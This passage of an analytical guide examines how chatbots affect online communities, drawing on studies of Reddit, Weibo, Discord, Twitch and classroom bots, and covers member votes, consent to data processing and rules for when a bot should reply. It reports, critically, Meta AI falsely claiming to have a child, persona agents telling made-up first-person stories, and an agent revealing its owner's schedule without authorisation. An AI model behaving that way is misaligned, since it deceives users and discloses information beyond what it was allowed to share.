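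How the eager bot compares with no bot depends on the weights. It raises A by 40 points and lowers H by 30, so it scores higher than no bot whenever 0.4 times the weight on A exceeds 0.3 times the weight on H. With a weight of 0.1 on A, this happens once the weight on H drops below about 0.13. If the two weights in the example are swapped, the eager bot scores 0.73 and no bot scores 0.68. Someone who thinks members mostly want an answer, and don't much care who gives it, should therefore prefer the eager bot to none.

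Two of the example's results depend less on the choice of weights. The bot that answers only leftover posts comes first under any positive weights, because it adds answers without reducing anyone else's. With any two weights that add up to 0.3, the club scores 0.68 before any bot and 0.59 after losing the eager one, because people give all the answers in both cases.

The ranking also depends on how many answers members stop giving. With the original weights, a bot that guarantees an answer to every post does better than no bot as long as members still answer more than 40% of posts. The assumption that their answers halve may be too pessimistic. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) reports an experiment in which replies between people fell by just over a quarter with a generic AI and held steady with AIs that had personas. A fall of just over a quarter would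 take the club from 60% to about 44%, and the eager bot would be very slightly ahead. The restrained bot could also reduce members' answers, because Tomas may ignore more posts if he learns that Juno will answer the ones he ignores.

The formula leaves out, among other things, how departures spread and how Mara differs from a member who never posts. Ren and Kraut (2014) built a much fuller agent-based model of an online community that simulates each member individually. Social ties may also protect a group in ways that a count of answers doesn't measure. *Good Question!* (2026) reviews research showing that activity on Stack Overflow fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while Reddit's programming communities, which have stronger social ties, saw no comparable drop. The two sites differ in other ways too, so social ties may not fully explain the result.

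### A target for the film club

A usable target doesn't need the formula, but it does need to cover the members and the group separately and to leave out Juno's own messages. It can count reciprocated exchanges, in which two members reply to each other with no bot message between. For the film club, the organiser might write:

1. Of the members who had a reciprocated exchange last month, the share who have one again this month is no lower than it was before Juno came.
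2. At least ten members have a reciprocated exchange each month.
3. Members answer at least 60% of one another's posts, as they did before Juno came.

The first line covers member retention and the second covers the group's survival. The third is included because the eager bot in the example cut members' answers in half while barely changing how many people came back. All three are floors, so the organiser has no reason to push for more activity once the club is above them. The ten and the 60% apply only to this invented club, and another host would set these numbers from their own group's records before adding a bot.

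The target doesn't require the club to keep Juno. If members gradually stop using the bot and all three lines still hold, the club has lost very little, even though the vendor has lost a customer.

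## Asking the members before the bot joins

The film club's organiser added Juno without asking anyone, so members who disliked the idea could object only after the bot had joined. An organiser who wants to ask first has to decide whether to hold a vote, what to tell members, which channels the bot may enter, what it may remember and who can remove it. The last three are the terms members would vote on, so it makes sense to draft them before the vote.

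### Setting the terms

Four friends can settle all this by talking. In a club of forty, a vote lets quieter members object without starting an argument, but the result depends on which options the organiser offers. Suppose thirty members vote. Twelve want no bot, ten want it in one channel and eight want it everywhere. The twelve and the eight would all accept the bot in one channel as their second choice. If the organiser offers all three options, "no bot" wins with twelve votes, although the other eighteen would rather have a bot in one channel than none. If the organiser leaves out "no bot", one channel wins by 22 to 8, and nobody learns that twelve members didn't want the bot at all.

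Holding two votes avoids both problems. In the first, members choose where the bot could go, and one channel wins 22 to 8. In the second, they decide whether they want the bot on those terms, and they approve it 18 to 12. The organiser should say beforehand whether the result is binding and for how long. Members may change their minds after using the bot, so a month's trial followed by another vote is safer than permanent approval. The later vote can also measure how well the bot has done.

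Before voting, members need to know which company runs the bot, whether it posts uninvited, which messages it reads, and whether the vendor keeps those messages or trains on them. Describing it only as "a fun film bot" leaves out what they might object to. People who join later will have missed the vote, so the information should stay somewhere they'll see it, such as a pinned message.

On Discord, permission to read a channel is separate from permission to post in it. If the organiser restricts only posting, Juno can't post in the channel where members talk about their health but can still read every message there. A member who votes for "one channel" probably expects the bot not to read or post in any other.

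Memory is harder to settle. A companion without any can't keep up a running joke, but one that remembers everything might ask Mara, in front of the whole club, about a job interview she mentioned in March. The club could let Juno save only what members tell it to save, as long as they can see and delete what it has saved.

Someone besides the organiser should be able to remove the bot, in case it causes problems while the organiser is away. The organiser may not have full control if the platform supplies the bot. Tubefilter (2023) reported that Discord introduced an AI version of Clyde, its mascot bot, in March 2023. In a post on Discord's support forum, *Regarding the current reveal of Discord pushing their AI Bot onto servers*, a user complained that Clyde was appearing on servers without their owners' consent. The user had heard this from others, so the post is better evidence of distrust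 than of what Discord did.

### The gay gamers' Discord server

A vote also requires a host who will accept the result. 404 Media's *Anthropic Exec Forces AI Chatbot on Gay Discord Community, Members Flee* describes a Discord community for gay gamers whose members voted to restrict Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to its own channel. Jason Clinton, a moderator there and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, overrode them.

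The dispute dates from late 2025. 3L3C's blog post *When AI Hurts Community*, which retells the story, places it in that year's holiday season. 404 Media's podcast episode *Is Wiping a Phone a Crime?* covers it alongside Disney's investment in OpenAI, which the companies announced in December 2025.

Members who spoke anonymously to 404 Media said a once vibrant server had become a ghost town. They blamed both the chatbot and Clinton's behaviour after its launch. 3L3C adds some secondhand details. The poll asked how to integrate Claude and didn't offer the option of leaving it out. The bot was supposed to have a limited scope, but it mentioned things members had said in other channels. Members also objected that they had joined to connect with each other, not to talk to Claude.

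Clinton said that he had honoured the vote by making changes in response to it. He told members that he had to consider everyone's preferences, which meant that "the mob doesn't get to rule". After the launch, he said that "we're bringing a new kind of sentience into existence". When members raised privacy concerns, one reply, in 3L3C's paraphrase, was that Discord already ran everything through a language model for trust and safety.

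The point about preferences has some merit, because a majority vote ignores how strongly people feel, and some members may have wanted Claude in every channel. But if the bot has its own channel, those who like it can use it there without affecting everyone else, whereas if it is in every channel, members who dislike it have to put up with it or leave. The privacy reply has a similar weakness, because members can accept a filter that scans for abuse and still not want a named character bringing up what they said elsewhere.

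Clinton's two roles made the override harder to accept. He was a host who also worked for the vendor, so even if he acted purely as a member who liked the bot, the others had reason to wonder whose interests he put first.

We can't tell from this case how the bot itself affected the community, because it arrived together with the moderator's decision to override the members' vote. Some members may have left over Claude's messages and others over how the moderator treated the vote. Even without a bot, a server might empty after a moderator overrode a vote about politics or membership rules. Comparing message counts from before and after would show how far activity fell, but separating the causes would require comparisons with other groups, including some that had voted to have the bot everywhere. The people who described a ghost town were also angry about how it came about, so their account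 is a poor measure of how many members left.

### BabyBot on Twitch

BabyBot, a chatbot on the livestreaming site Twitch in 2019, had a much warmer reception, although its designers didn't put its arrival to a vote either. Seering, Luria and colleagues (*It Takes a Village*, 2020) got consent from the streamer who ran the channel and observed the community before deploying the bot. They told viewers about it through a notice in the chat and a link on the video, and reposted the link every half hour. The bot ignored messages from viewers who opted out.

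The bot's theme was a child growing up. Over three weeks it spent three streaming sessions as a baby, two as a toddler, two as an adolescent and three as a teenager. The baby gurgled, and members could type commands to feed it, sing to it or hold it. From the toddler phase onward, the bot also generated phrases with a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on which words have tended to follow the previous ones. The program drew only on the channel's own chat during the study. Many of the bot's sentences made little sense, but members could recognise their own words in them. The researchers kept a list of banned words, and a researcher watched the bot whenever it was running, ready to shut it down.

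During the study, 46 people posted 5,716 messages. Most of these people never addressed the bot, and the 18 who did addressed it in 550 messages. The bot posted 1,154 messages, about 600 of them unprompted.

Members treated raising the bot as a shared joke. One kept feeding it vodka and was proud when it later mentioned vodka. Others teased that member for ruining the bot, and told it off when it talked about hitting. The bot asked some questions about particular people in the channel, and members answered with compliments and jokes about one another. Once it began forming full sentences, they discussed new names, ran a poll and called it PeteBot. Soon afterwards, a regular bought it a $5 subscription to the channel, which nearly all the regulars had, and people began to include it in their greetings.

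*Designing Chatbots as Community-Owned Agents* (Luria, Seering and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why members felt the bot was theirs. Members had shaped what it said and what it was called. They felt responsible for how it turned out, since anyone's message could influence it. The bot also sometimes said things to one member that seemed personal. When it told a woman whom the others teased as the channel's "mother" that she was nobody's mom, she was delighted.

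These reasons are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them afterwards by reading the chat. They didn't test a version of the bot that members couldn't shape. Their transcripts cover only the three weeks when the bot was present, so the study can't show that members talked to each other more than before. Over such a short period, novelty could also explain much of the enthusiasm.

A host would find it harder to repeat this with a commercial companion. As Luria and colleagues point out, vendors control their bots and collect the data, so members may get only a false sense of ownership. A modern bot is also fluent from the start, so members have less to teach it. If the vendor allows hosts to edit these settings, the film club could still write Juno's character description together, choose its name and vote on changes, though a vendor update might undo some of that work.

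Consultation alone doesn't explain the difference between BabyBot and the Discord server. BabyBot was a toy that could barely form a sentence. It ran in a small channel where most people already knew each other, several years before chatbots like Claude became common. But its use of members' messages was unusually easy to see. Members knew that it read the whole chat, and it reused their words in public.

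### Agreeing to a bot's presence and to its processing

Members of a private chat may know much less about what happens to their messages. Leonardo Borges, an engineer, built Liv, a personal agent that runs on Claude and has its own name, picture, phone number and long-term memory. Liv could book restaurants and had access to his calendar and email. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) covers two months in which he put Liv into nine WhatsApp and Signal groups with roughly fifteen to twenty friends. The study uses about 16,000 messages from seven conversations, including some from before Liv arrived, and twelve structured interviews that friends completed in writing through an online form.

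In one group, Borges asked each member by name whether they were comfortable with Liv joining. He added it to other groups without asking, and some friends set up a group to try to break it.

In a Portuguese-speaking group, a mother who had agreed to Liv's presence shared a photo of her baby and was hurt when the bot didn't react. Nobody had told her that Liv's software would process the photo and could keep information from it in a memory store that Borges controlled. She had agreed that the bot could be in the chat and take part, but consenting to processing would have meant agreeing that the software could read, store and later use what she posted. The person who complained about Clyde on the forum made much the same distinction, separately refusing to let bots join servers and to let them learn from messages.

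A bot can reveal a member's private information to the group or pass what members say there to people outside it. When a friend suggested a Friday lunch, Liv told the group that Borges's day looked open apart from a family call at 11pm, which he hadn't authorised it to share. If Liv saves something from one chat to a memory file and the software loads that file in another, people who weren't in the first chat may learn what somebody said there. OpenAI's ban on memories in ChatGPT's group chats limited this risk.

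The two kinds of consent overlap slightly, although Borges and Gill call them categorically distinct. A bot can't answer a message without processing it, so anyone who agrees to talk to Juno has to accept that much. They can still refuse to let it read messages meant for other people, keep messages after the conversation or pass them to the vendor for training.

A majority of the film club can reasonably decide whether Juno posts in the channel, since everyone shares it, but it's harder to see why eighteen members should be able to hand over the messages of the other twelve. An individual opt-out like BabyBot's solves part of the problem if the software drops opted-out members' messages before they reach the vendor. Another member could still quote those messages to Juno, though, and the bot will reply oddly when it has missed half of an exchange. If many members opt out, the club should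 probably keep Juno in a separate channel that they can avoid.

Borges and Gill ran into the same gap. Their friends had agreed to fill in the form, but that agreement didn't clearly cover analysis of the group chats. Before submitting the paper, the researchers asked permission from all thirteen people whose messages they used, and all agreed. They also showed the mother the passages about her, in her own language, and let her revise or withhold them. Asking late is better than not asking, but by then the messages were already in the collection, and it's awkward to refuse a friend who has nearly finished a paper.

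The paper discloses that Borges built the bot, took part in the chats, chose and coded the excerpts alone, and sells a subscription product, Liv4All, based on it. His friends may have been kinder about Liv than strangers would be, and the study leaves out people who declined to have the bot in their group or dropped out silently. None of the twelve respondents called Liv just a tool without qualification, and three built agents of their own, but those results are weak evidence of how an ordinary club would react. Borges's impression that the chats became livelier is even weaker evidence, and he allows that novelty may explain it. The point about processing is more reliable because it depends on where the software sends and stores messages, which a host can check without relying on anyone's opinion of the bot.

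Borges could also suspend Liv instantly, but he, rather than the group, controlled the switch. Borges and Gill recommend that group members have their own way to limit or control an agent, whatever its builder prefers. The film club could let any two members pause Juno until the next vote.

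## Deciding when the bot speaks and whom it answers

Pausing Juno stops everything it does, including what members like. The organiser can often fix a problem by changing only when Juno replies, how it handles a question, or which channel it posts in.

| Setting | What speaks for it | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only when a member names it | It rarely interrupts anyone | One or two members talk to it all evening in the main channel |
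| Replies to posts that have gone unanswered for a set time | It leaves members the first chance to answer | More and more posts go unanswered until the time runs out |
| Replies freely | It can revive a silent channel | Its messages land between two members who were already talking |
| Answers questions itself | The asker gets help quickly | Members who used to answer do so less |
| Passes questions to a member | Two members may end up talking | The same person gets every question, or stops responding |
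| Posts in the shared channel | Members can correct it or add to what it says | Members mute the channel |
| Posts in its own channel | Members can easily ignore it | Questions that members used to ask each other move there |

### When large platforms let a bot reply

A rule that Juno replies only when named would have kept it from starting Thursday's conversation, but might not have shortened one that Mara started. Some bots treat a reply to their own message as a mention, so a bot that ends every message with a question can keep an exchange going without anyone typing its name. A host should check how the software defines a mention before relying on this rule.

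In ChatGPT's group chats, which have since closed, members could always get a reply by writing "ChatGPT" in a message, and the bot could also reply without being mentioned. OpenAI said at the launch in November 2025 that it had taught ChatGPT to follow the conversation and decide from context when to respond and when to stay quiet. ChatGPT could also react with an emoji, which acknowledges a message without adding another. Each group could give it custom instructions, so a host could have asked it to stay out of conversations between two members. OpenAI's announcement gave no criteria for when ChatGPT should stay quiet, so a group could learn how it behaved only by using it.

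Meta set its assistant, Meta AI, to reply in Facebook groups when someone tagged it or when a question had gone unanswered for an hour, and group administrators could turn it off, according to Fiesler (2024) in *AI chatbots are intruding into online communities*. In one education group, it replied that it had a child "who is also 2e", meaning both gifted and disabled, in a New York City school programme. Willison (2024), in *9th June 2024*, called that reply inexcusable.

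Waiting an hour gave people the first chance to answer, but their silence doesn't mean a bot has anything useful to say. Meta AI's reply offered a parent's experience, which it couldn't have. Fiesler argues that online support communities are best left to humans. A host who uses a waiting rule elsewhere can at least limit it to questions that don't depend on personal experience.

Free reply has had its largest trial on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. Its Comment Robot searches the platform for posts, detects their meaning and mood, and writes a reply, which might congratulate a user on good news or compliment a selfie, according to Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement* (2024). Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov (2024), in *Is Social Bot Socializing?*, found that posts with a bot comment drew more engagement from other users, but that the people who received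 these comments didn't significantly change how they posted afterwards. The team confirmed the gain in engagement in an online experiment that randomly assigned posts to receive a human comment, a bot comment or none, according to Gies College of Business (2025).

Users also complained that the bot's comments were offensive or frightening. Some formed a "Robert Victims Coalition", named after the bot's nickname, and Cheng put the number of protesters at 110,000 in *Victims of Weibo’s ‘offensive’ and ‘terrifying’ chatbot form coalition*. The researchers measured engagement in likes and comments, so a comment mocking the bot may raise the count as much as one congratulating the poster. Most people on Weibo's public feed are strangers to each other, so a club could react quite differently.

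### Rule-based bots on Reddit

Communities on Reddit, called subreddits, have a longer history with bots. Safadi, Lalor and Berente studied how bots changed the way people there interacted in *The Effect of Bots on Human Interaction in Online Communities* (2021) and a 2024 journal version with the same title. The journal version covers almost 70 million posts from subreddits where bot activity increased between 2005 and 2019.

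These bots followed fixed rules and couldn't hold a conversation. WikiTextBot, for example, looked for posts that linked to Wikipedia and replied with a summary of the page (Roddel, 2025, *Bots increase online user engagement but stifle meaningful discussion, study shows*). Safadi and colleagues call such bots "reflexive" because something in a post triggers them, and use "supervisory" for bots that enforce rules, for instance by deleting posts.

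The researchers treated each subreddit as a network in which replies connect people, and examined three properties of the connections between humans:

- Direct reciprocity means that two people reply to each other. Tomas answers Mara, and Mara answers Tomas.
- Generalised reciprocity means that people pass replies on instead of returning them. Tomas answers Mara, and Mara later answers someone else.
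- Preferential attachment is the tendency of people who already have many connections to gain more, which centres a network on a few members.

*Helper bots in online communities diminish human interaction*, an article by Lalor reprinted on johansen.se, reports that direct reciprocity fell and generalised reciprocity rose as reflexive bots became more active. People came into contact with more people but had fewer back-and-forth discussions. As supervisory bots became more active, preferential attachment fell, and key members had fewer connections. Direct reciprocity matters most for the film club because it comes closest to the reciprocated exchanges in the club's target.

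Lalor thinks bots now write replies that people would otherwise have written. This is plausible for a bot that answers questions, but less so for WikiTextBot, because few people would have summarized a Wikipedia page themselves. Lalor also points out that bots help people find content they would otherwise have missed. If that brings in visitors who comment once and leave, reciprocity could fall even if regular members talk to each other as much as before.

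The statistical method, panel vector autoregression, uses earlier values of bot activity and the network measures to predict later values of both. It can therefore show whether bot activity precedes or follows a change in the network, but it can't rule out every possible cause of both, such as a surge of new members.

Roddel and Lalor give the direction of these changes but no effect sizes. With almost 70 million posts, even a tiny change can be statistically detectable. A host can learn from the study that back-and-forth discussion tended to fall as reflexive bots became more active, but can't use it to estimate how much conversation a club would lose.

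The 2021 version also associates reflexive bots with greater "depth of discourse", which seems to conflict with less back-and-forth. The two are compatible if depth means the length of a chain of replies, because a chain of ten replies can come from ten different people.

Today's conversational bots may have different effects. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) still leaves their influence on how people interact with one another to future research.

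### A discussion experiment with 221 students

Chakraborty and colleagues tested language-model bots directly in a four-day experiment in November 2026. Undergraduates in a marketing course discussed Thanksgiving memories for extra credit. The software gave them invented names and assigned each new arrival to the least populated of nine threads. Three threads had no AI, three had generic AI agents, and three had agents with personas based on the writing styles of Reddit users.

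Each thread with AI had four agents. After every two human comments, the software picked an agent at random and gave it a chance to respond. The threads didn't label the agents as AI, although all the students knew beforehand that AI might take part.

| | No AI | Generic agents | Persona agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who got no reply from a person or an agent | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
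| Comments per student | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Students who posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Average similarity between students' posts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| "Felt heard", out of 7 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

The figure in the first row falls steeply because it counts replies from the agents, which answered 67–71% of students. In the generic threads, 74 students wrote about 26 replies to one another, so at most 26 of them got a reply from a person. At least 65% got none, slightly more than in the threads without AI.

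Replies between students barely rose with the persona agents, if at all. The difference between 0.48 and 0.50 is about two replies. The fall with the generic agents is also small, at about nine replies across three threads, and one unusually chatty thread could account for it. Students in the generic threads also wrote about 24 replies to the agents, which is about 15 more than the fall in replies between students. Since they posted no more comments overall, most of those 15 probably replaced comments addressed to the whole thread.

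Students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, while those who got one later had typically left. Nobody in the threads without AI got a reply that quickly. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the agents sustained participation mainly when they responded while the student was still there. But the share of students who posted a second time was almost the same in all three conditions, so the quick replies may mostly have gone to people who would have posted again anyway.

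The clearest benefit was that students' posts became more varied. Software converted the meaning of each of the first 15 human posts in a thread into a list of numbers and compared every pair, with a lower score meaning that the posts were less alike. With AI, students talked more about games, films and other holidays, and concentrated less on common themes such as football and Thanksgiving meals with friends. The scores fell about as far with the persona agents, so the change wasn't simply a result of students talking to each other less. More variety would help a group that wants new ideas, but the film club might find it harder to keep a discussion on one film.

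The generic agents also asked questions more often, in 68% of their comments, compared with 54% of the persona agents'. The persona agents wrote in the first person 94% of the time, compared with 7% for the generic agents. Students answered 31% of the generic agents' comments and 24% of the persona agents'.

When a bot asks a question, people are expected to reply to the bot, whereas a story leaves them freer to respond to each other. That may be why students in the persona threads kept answering one another, though the experiment wasn't designed to separate the effect of questions from that of a persona's other features.

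A host can't simply copy the persona agents, because they told first-person stories about experiences an AI can't have, such as family Thanksgivings. These stories were false in the same way as Meta AI's claim to have a child, although the students knew that AI might be present. Juno could instead comment on a film without ending on a question or pretending to have seen it at the cinema, but Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test an agent like that.

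Students in the generic threads felt most heard, even though they answered one another least. A host who asked members only whether they felt heard would therefore have preferred the generic agents. The students were strangers using invented names and were required to post only once, so they had few existing conversations for an agent to displace.

### Separate channels for people and a bot

VRChat, a social app for virtual reality, has an official Discord server with one channel where users ask each other for help and another where they ask a bot called Kapa.ai. *Comparative Analysis of Human vs. AI-powered Support in VRChat Communities on Discord* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) compares ten months of messages from the two channels, from August 2023 to June 2024.

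The peer channel had 8.6 replies per question and the AI channel had 8.7. Zhang and colleagues interpret these similar ratios as a sign that both channels were collaborative, but the bot wrote 19,920 of the 25,356 replies in the AI channel, partly because it split each answer into three messages. People wrote only 1.9 replies per question there, and some of those were follow-up questions to the bot.

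The peer channel had many clusters of connected users, and some experienced users were active across several of them. In the AI channel, most connections led to the bot. This is almost inevitable in a channel for asking a bot questions, so it doesn't show that the bot made anyone less sociable.

Users in the peer channel also wrote "same problem here" under unsolved questions, which a question-answering bot can't honestly say. These replies showed the asker that they weren't alone and kept the problem visible. One of these threads grew to more than 650 replies over about six months, by which time users had largely solved the problem. An immediate correct answer would have helped the first asker more, but would have left the others with much less to talk about.

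Peer support had gaps as well. In September 2023, someone wrote a long, careful question about finger tracking on a controller and never got a reply. Another user, who had entered the wrong age on their account, asked the bot after getting no answer from other users. One user did the reverse. After the bot suggested code that didn't seem to work in VRChat, they took the problem to the peer channel and explained what the bot had proposed.

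The study can't show whether the AI channel drew questions away from people. The AI channel opened only four weeks after the peer channel, which leaves little earlier activity for comparison, and users chose where to post. The bot also couldn't read screenshots, so users had a good reason to ask each other about visual problems.

### Passing a question to a member

Users in VRChat had to carry questions between channels themselves. Zhang and colleagues propose that the bot could carry a question to the peer channel when it is unsure of an answer. The asker would approve the post and decide whether to be named, and the post would be labeled as written by AI. In the peer channel, the bot would ask questions but not answer them. The researchers haven't tested this, but a host could try it with a bot that has its own channel. If Mara asked Juno there which of a director's films to watch first,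 Juno could offer to post the question in the main channel, where Tomas would see it.

A bot can also answer a question and point to the people it learned from. Wang, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Instead of Replacing Online Coding Communities with AI*, built a chatbot called ChatCommunity for Kaggle, a site where data scientists share code. It works in three steps:

1. The software finds up to ten relevant passages in Kaggle users' posts.
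2. GPT-4o writes an answer based on those passages.
3. A panel below the answer shows previews of the posts, with each author's name and picture, the numbers of votes, views and comments, and a link.

In a lab study, 28 learners worked through four data-science tasks, each with a different kind of help. When they used ChatCommunity, 22 of them opened a total of 77 original posts. Ten said they did so to check the chatbot's answer, and four to interact with the post's author. The learners rated the reliability of ChatCommunity's information 6.5 out of 7, and 5.2 for a version that used the same system to write answers but hid the posts.

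Only two people voted for posts, and they voted for three between them. The links therefore led people to read the community's posts much more than to participate. Wang and colleagues reasonably regard reading as a first step towards participation, but a session of about an hour can't show whether readers go on to participate. Most of the learners said they would contribute more if the chatbot cited their posts. That is encouraging, but saying so in a paid study is easier than contributing afterwards.

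Going from reading a post to talking with its author may be easier in a club. If Juno links to a post Tomas wrote in May about the director, Mara can reply to him in a channel he already reads. The host would have to exclude posts by members who have opted out and stop Juno from always choosing the same people. ChatCommunity ranked posts by relevance unless users changed the setting, and 16 of the 28 learners switched to ranking by votes. In a club, ranking by votes would send most questions to whoever is already popular.

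### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less once bot replies are excluded from the counts. In the student experiment, far fewer people went without a reply, while the Reddit study found less back-and-forth between humans. These results are compatible, because a bot can answer everyone while people answer each other no more than before. On Weibo, bot comments brought more people to a post but didn't lead the poster to write more. There is better evidence that bots can bring more people into contact or add replies than that they get two people to keep talking.

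The rest probably depends on what would have happened without the bot. Most of the students would have received no reply, so the agents had few human answers to replace. In an established community where people usually answer each other, an equally active bot could replace many more. The film club example follows the same logic. But this is an inference across very different studies. The age of the bots could also matter, and so could the length of observation, which was four days in one case and up to 14 years in the other.

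None of these studies tested a waiting rule. The agents in the student experiment got a turn after every two human comments, whether or not somebody was about to answer. The case for waiting is therefore based on reasoning about displacement, and a host who adopts the rule should check its effect in their own group.

### Choosing how long to wait

A host can choose the waiting time from the group's own records. Suppose that the film club's organiser looks at 100 posts from before Juno arrived. Members answered 60 of them, 30 within an hour, 45 within four hours and 57 within a day. If members would have behaved the same way with Juno there, different waiting times would have had these effects:

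| Juno waits | Posts that Juno answers | Of those, posts that a member would have answered later |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100 | 60 |
| One hour | 70 | 30 |
| Four hours | 55 | 15 |
| One day | 43 | 3 |

With Meta's one-hour rule, Juno would answer 30 posts before a member did. Some members would still reply after Juno, so fewer than 30 member answers would be lost. With a one-day wait, at most three would be lost. An hour might be long enough in a group that answers within minutes or not at all.

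If the wait is long, the asker may lose interest by the next day. The students in the experiment often left within minutes, but they had come for a short task, and club members have other reasons to return. While the asker waits, Juno can link to a member's earlier post on the subject. Some questions don't need a wait. If Mara asks what time Friday's screening starts, Juno may as well tell her, because Tomas probably won't mind if he doesn't get to answer.

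If the club has voted to let Juno into its main channel, the organiser might start with these instructions:

1. Reply when a member names you. After three replies in a row to the same person, suggest moving to the bot channel.
2. Answer questions about dates, times and places immediately.
3. For other questions, link to a relevant post by a member, but don't link to the same member more than once a week.
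4. If nobody has answered after a day, answer briefly. Don't invent personal experience or end with a question.
5. Don't post while two members are replying to each other.

A language model may not follow all of these reliably, so it is safer for the vendor's software to enforce the one-day wait and the three-reply limit, if it can.

The organiser should repeat the count after a month. If members answer only 40 of 100 posts within a day, down from 57, they may have started leaving questions for Juno. Making Juno wait longer might not change that, because members would still know an answer was coming. The organiser could instead turn off the fourth instruction for a few weeks and see whether members start answering again. A host whose bot has been answering everything for a year should run the same test before choosing a waiting time, because the recent log only shows how quickly members answer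 when they know the bot will.

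## Fitting the bot to a classroom

A teacher could give a class bot much the same instructions as Juno's, but couldn't judge it by who comes back, since pupils usually have to attend. The teacher also chooses the bot and may make it part of the coursework. The course ends on a fixed date whether or not anyone likes the bot. The course is meant to help pupils learn, so they may need the bot less as the year goes on.

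Most bots that researchers have tested in classrooms are tutors that each student uses alone, not companions that a class shares. These trials are still useful to a host because several randomly assigned who could use a bot, and because schools keep exam and attendance records that clubs don't have.

### Retention when attendance is compulsory

In spring 2025, 16 schoolteachers wrote their own prompts for AI discussions and used them in 39 classrooms. When a teacher assigned a discussion, 85% of the class took part on average, according to *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026). In a voluntary online course two years earlier, only 14% of students used an optional chatbot. The students and bots also differed, but the 85% is better evidence that pupils do what their teacher asks than that they like talking to an AI.

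Pupils may make little use of a bot even when they are required to attend the sessions where it's available. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The trial randomly assigned whole grades to practise on Khan Academy, an online learning site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, during the remedial maths sessions that struggling pupils already had to attend. In the second year, 96% of pupils messaged Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Maths scores rose slightly, by about as much as earlier research on the same site would predict without the AI.

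Pupils in that trial left the remedial sessions as their maths improved, so a vendor tracking day-30 retention would have recorded each of them as a failure.

In a required course, each kind of retention mostly reflects a decision by the school:

| Measure | What mostly determines it | A more useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members still active | Attendance rules | How often students speak without the teacher calling on them |
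| Whether the group is still going | The school calendar | Whether classmates help each other outside lessons |
| Whether the group still uses the bot | Whether the teacher assigns it | Scores on an exam taken without the bot |

Retention still means something in a voluntary course, because students can drop out.

### Offering GPT-4 to an online coding class

Code in Place is a free online programming course from Stanford, with human teachers and small-group sections. In a 2023 experiment described in *The GPT Surprise* (2024), Nie, Chandak and colleagues offered a chatbot based on GPT-4 to about 60% of the course's 5,831 active students, chosen at random. These students got an email about it in the fourth week and a new button on the course home page. Before using the chatbot, they saw a short handout on the benefits and risks of such tools. Nine days after the offer, all students could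 take an optional four-hour exam.

By then, 14.2% of the students with access had used the chatbot. Of the students offered it, 44.1% took the exam, compared with 48.4% of those who weren't offered it. The two groups had completed homework at similar rates before the offer, but by week six the group with access was 4.6 percentage points behind.

These intent-to-treat comparisons are between everyone who got the offer and everyone who didn't, regardless of who used the tool. Leaving out the 86% who ignored it would have given the opposite answer. Among students with access, 62.4% of those who used the chatbot took the exam, compared with 41.1% of those who didn't. That 21-point gap can't simply be credited to the chatbot, because its users had already been attending more sections before it arrived. The film club's organiser could make the same mistake by comparing members who talk to Juno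 with members who don't, since those who talk to Juno may be talkative with everybody.

The fall in exam participation probably also included some students who were offered the chatbot but never opened it. If the offer had no effect on students who ignored it, similar students in the group without the offer would also have taken the exam at a rate of 41.1%. For that group to average 48.4%, more than 90% of its would-be users must have taken the exam, and having the chatbot must have cut that rate to 62.4%. A drop that large is hard to believe, so the offer itself probably discouraged some non-users.

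Nie and colleagues suggest several reasons why engagement fell. Almost 47% of the students said they wanted a programming job, and an email about an AI that writes code may have made that goal seem less realistic. Others may have distrusted AI or joined to learn from people. Beginners may also have been disheartened to see software easily do what they found hard. Earlier features announced in the same way had raised engagement, so emails in general weren't the problem.

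The evidence for any one reason is thin. Among students who got the offer, those who wanted a programming job took the exam about as often as the rest (43.4% vs. 44.7%). Some students may have left to learn from ChatGPT directly. Only about 2% said in a survey after the course that they had used ChatGPT elsewhere, but people who had quit the course for it probably wouldn't have answered. In 2023 the email may also have been some students' first close look at GPT-4, and a class today would find it less surprising.

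The effect may have differed between countries. In countries that rank low on the United Nations' Human Development Index, 42.3% of students with the offer took the exam, compared with 27.5% of those without it. This group included only 180 students, and the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

The users did seem to learn more, by an estimated 6.8 points on the exam (90% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.1). Nobody knows which students in the other group would have used the chatbot, so the researchers estimated this gain indirectly. For example, if offering a tool raises a group's average score by one point, but only one student in seven uses it and nobody else's score changes, the users gained an average of seven points. The researchers also had to estimate scores for students who skipped the exam.

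That estimate assumes that the offer changed scores only through use of the chatbot. This is doubtful, because the offer apparently also changed whether some non-users took the exam. The evidence for the fall in participation is therefore stronger than the evidence for the gain in learning. A teacher who announces a bot should also watch the students who never try it, since the announcement may affect them too.

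### Practising before class

The most encouraging result for class discussion comes from a bot that stayed out of the discussion. In autumn 2025, researchers at Columbia Business School ran an experiment with 759 MBA students in ten sections of a required strategy course. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class*, describe how each student prepared for two of ten sessions with a voice-based AI called CAiSEY:

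1. The student read the case and picked a side on a question, such as whether a publicly owned firm has an obligation to consider sustainability.
2. CAiSEY took the opposite side, and the two argued aloud until the student ended the conversation.
3. The student wrote a short reflection and received automatic feedback.
4. In class, a teaching assistant who didn't know who had used CAiSEY recorded every time a student spoke.

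Every student got two turns with CAiSEY, at randomly assigned times, so the researchers could compare students who had already practised with students who hadn't yet had a turn. They excluded contributions from students the instructor had cold-called.

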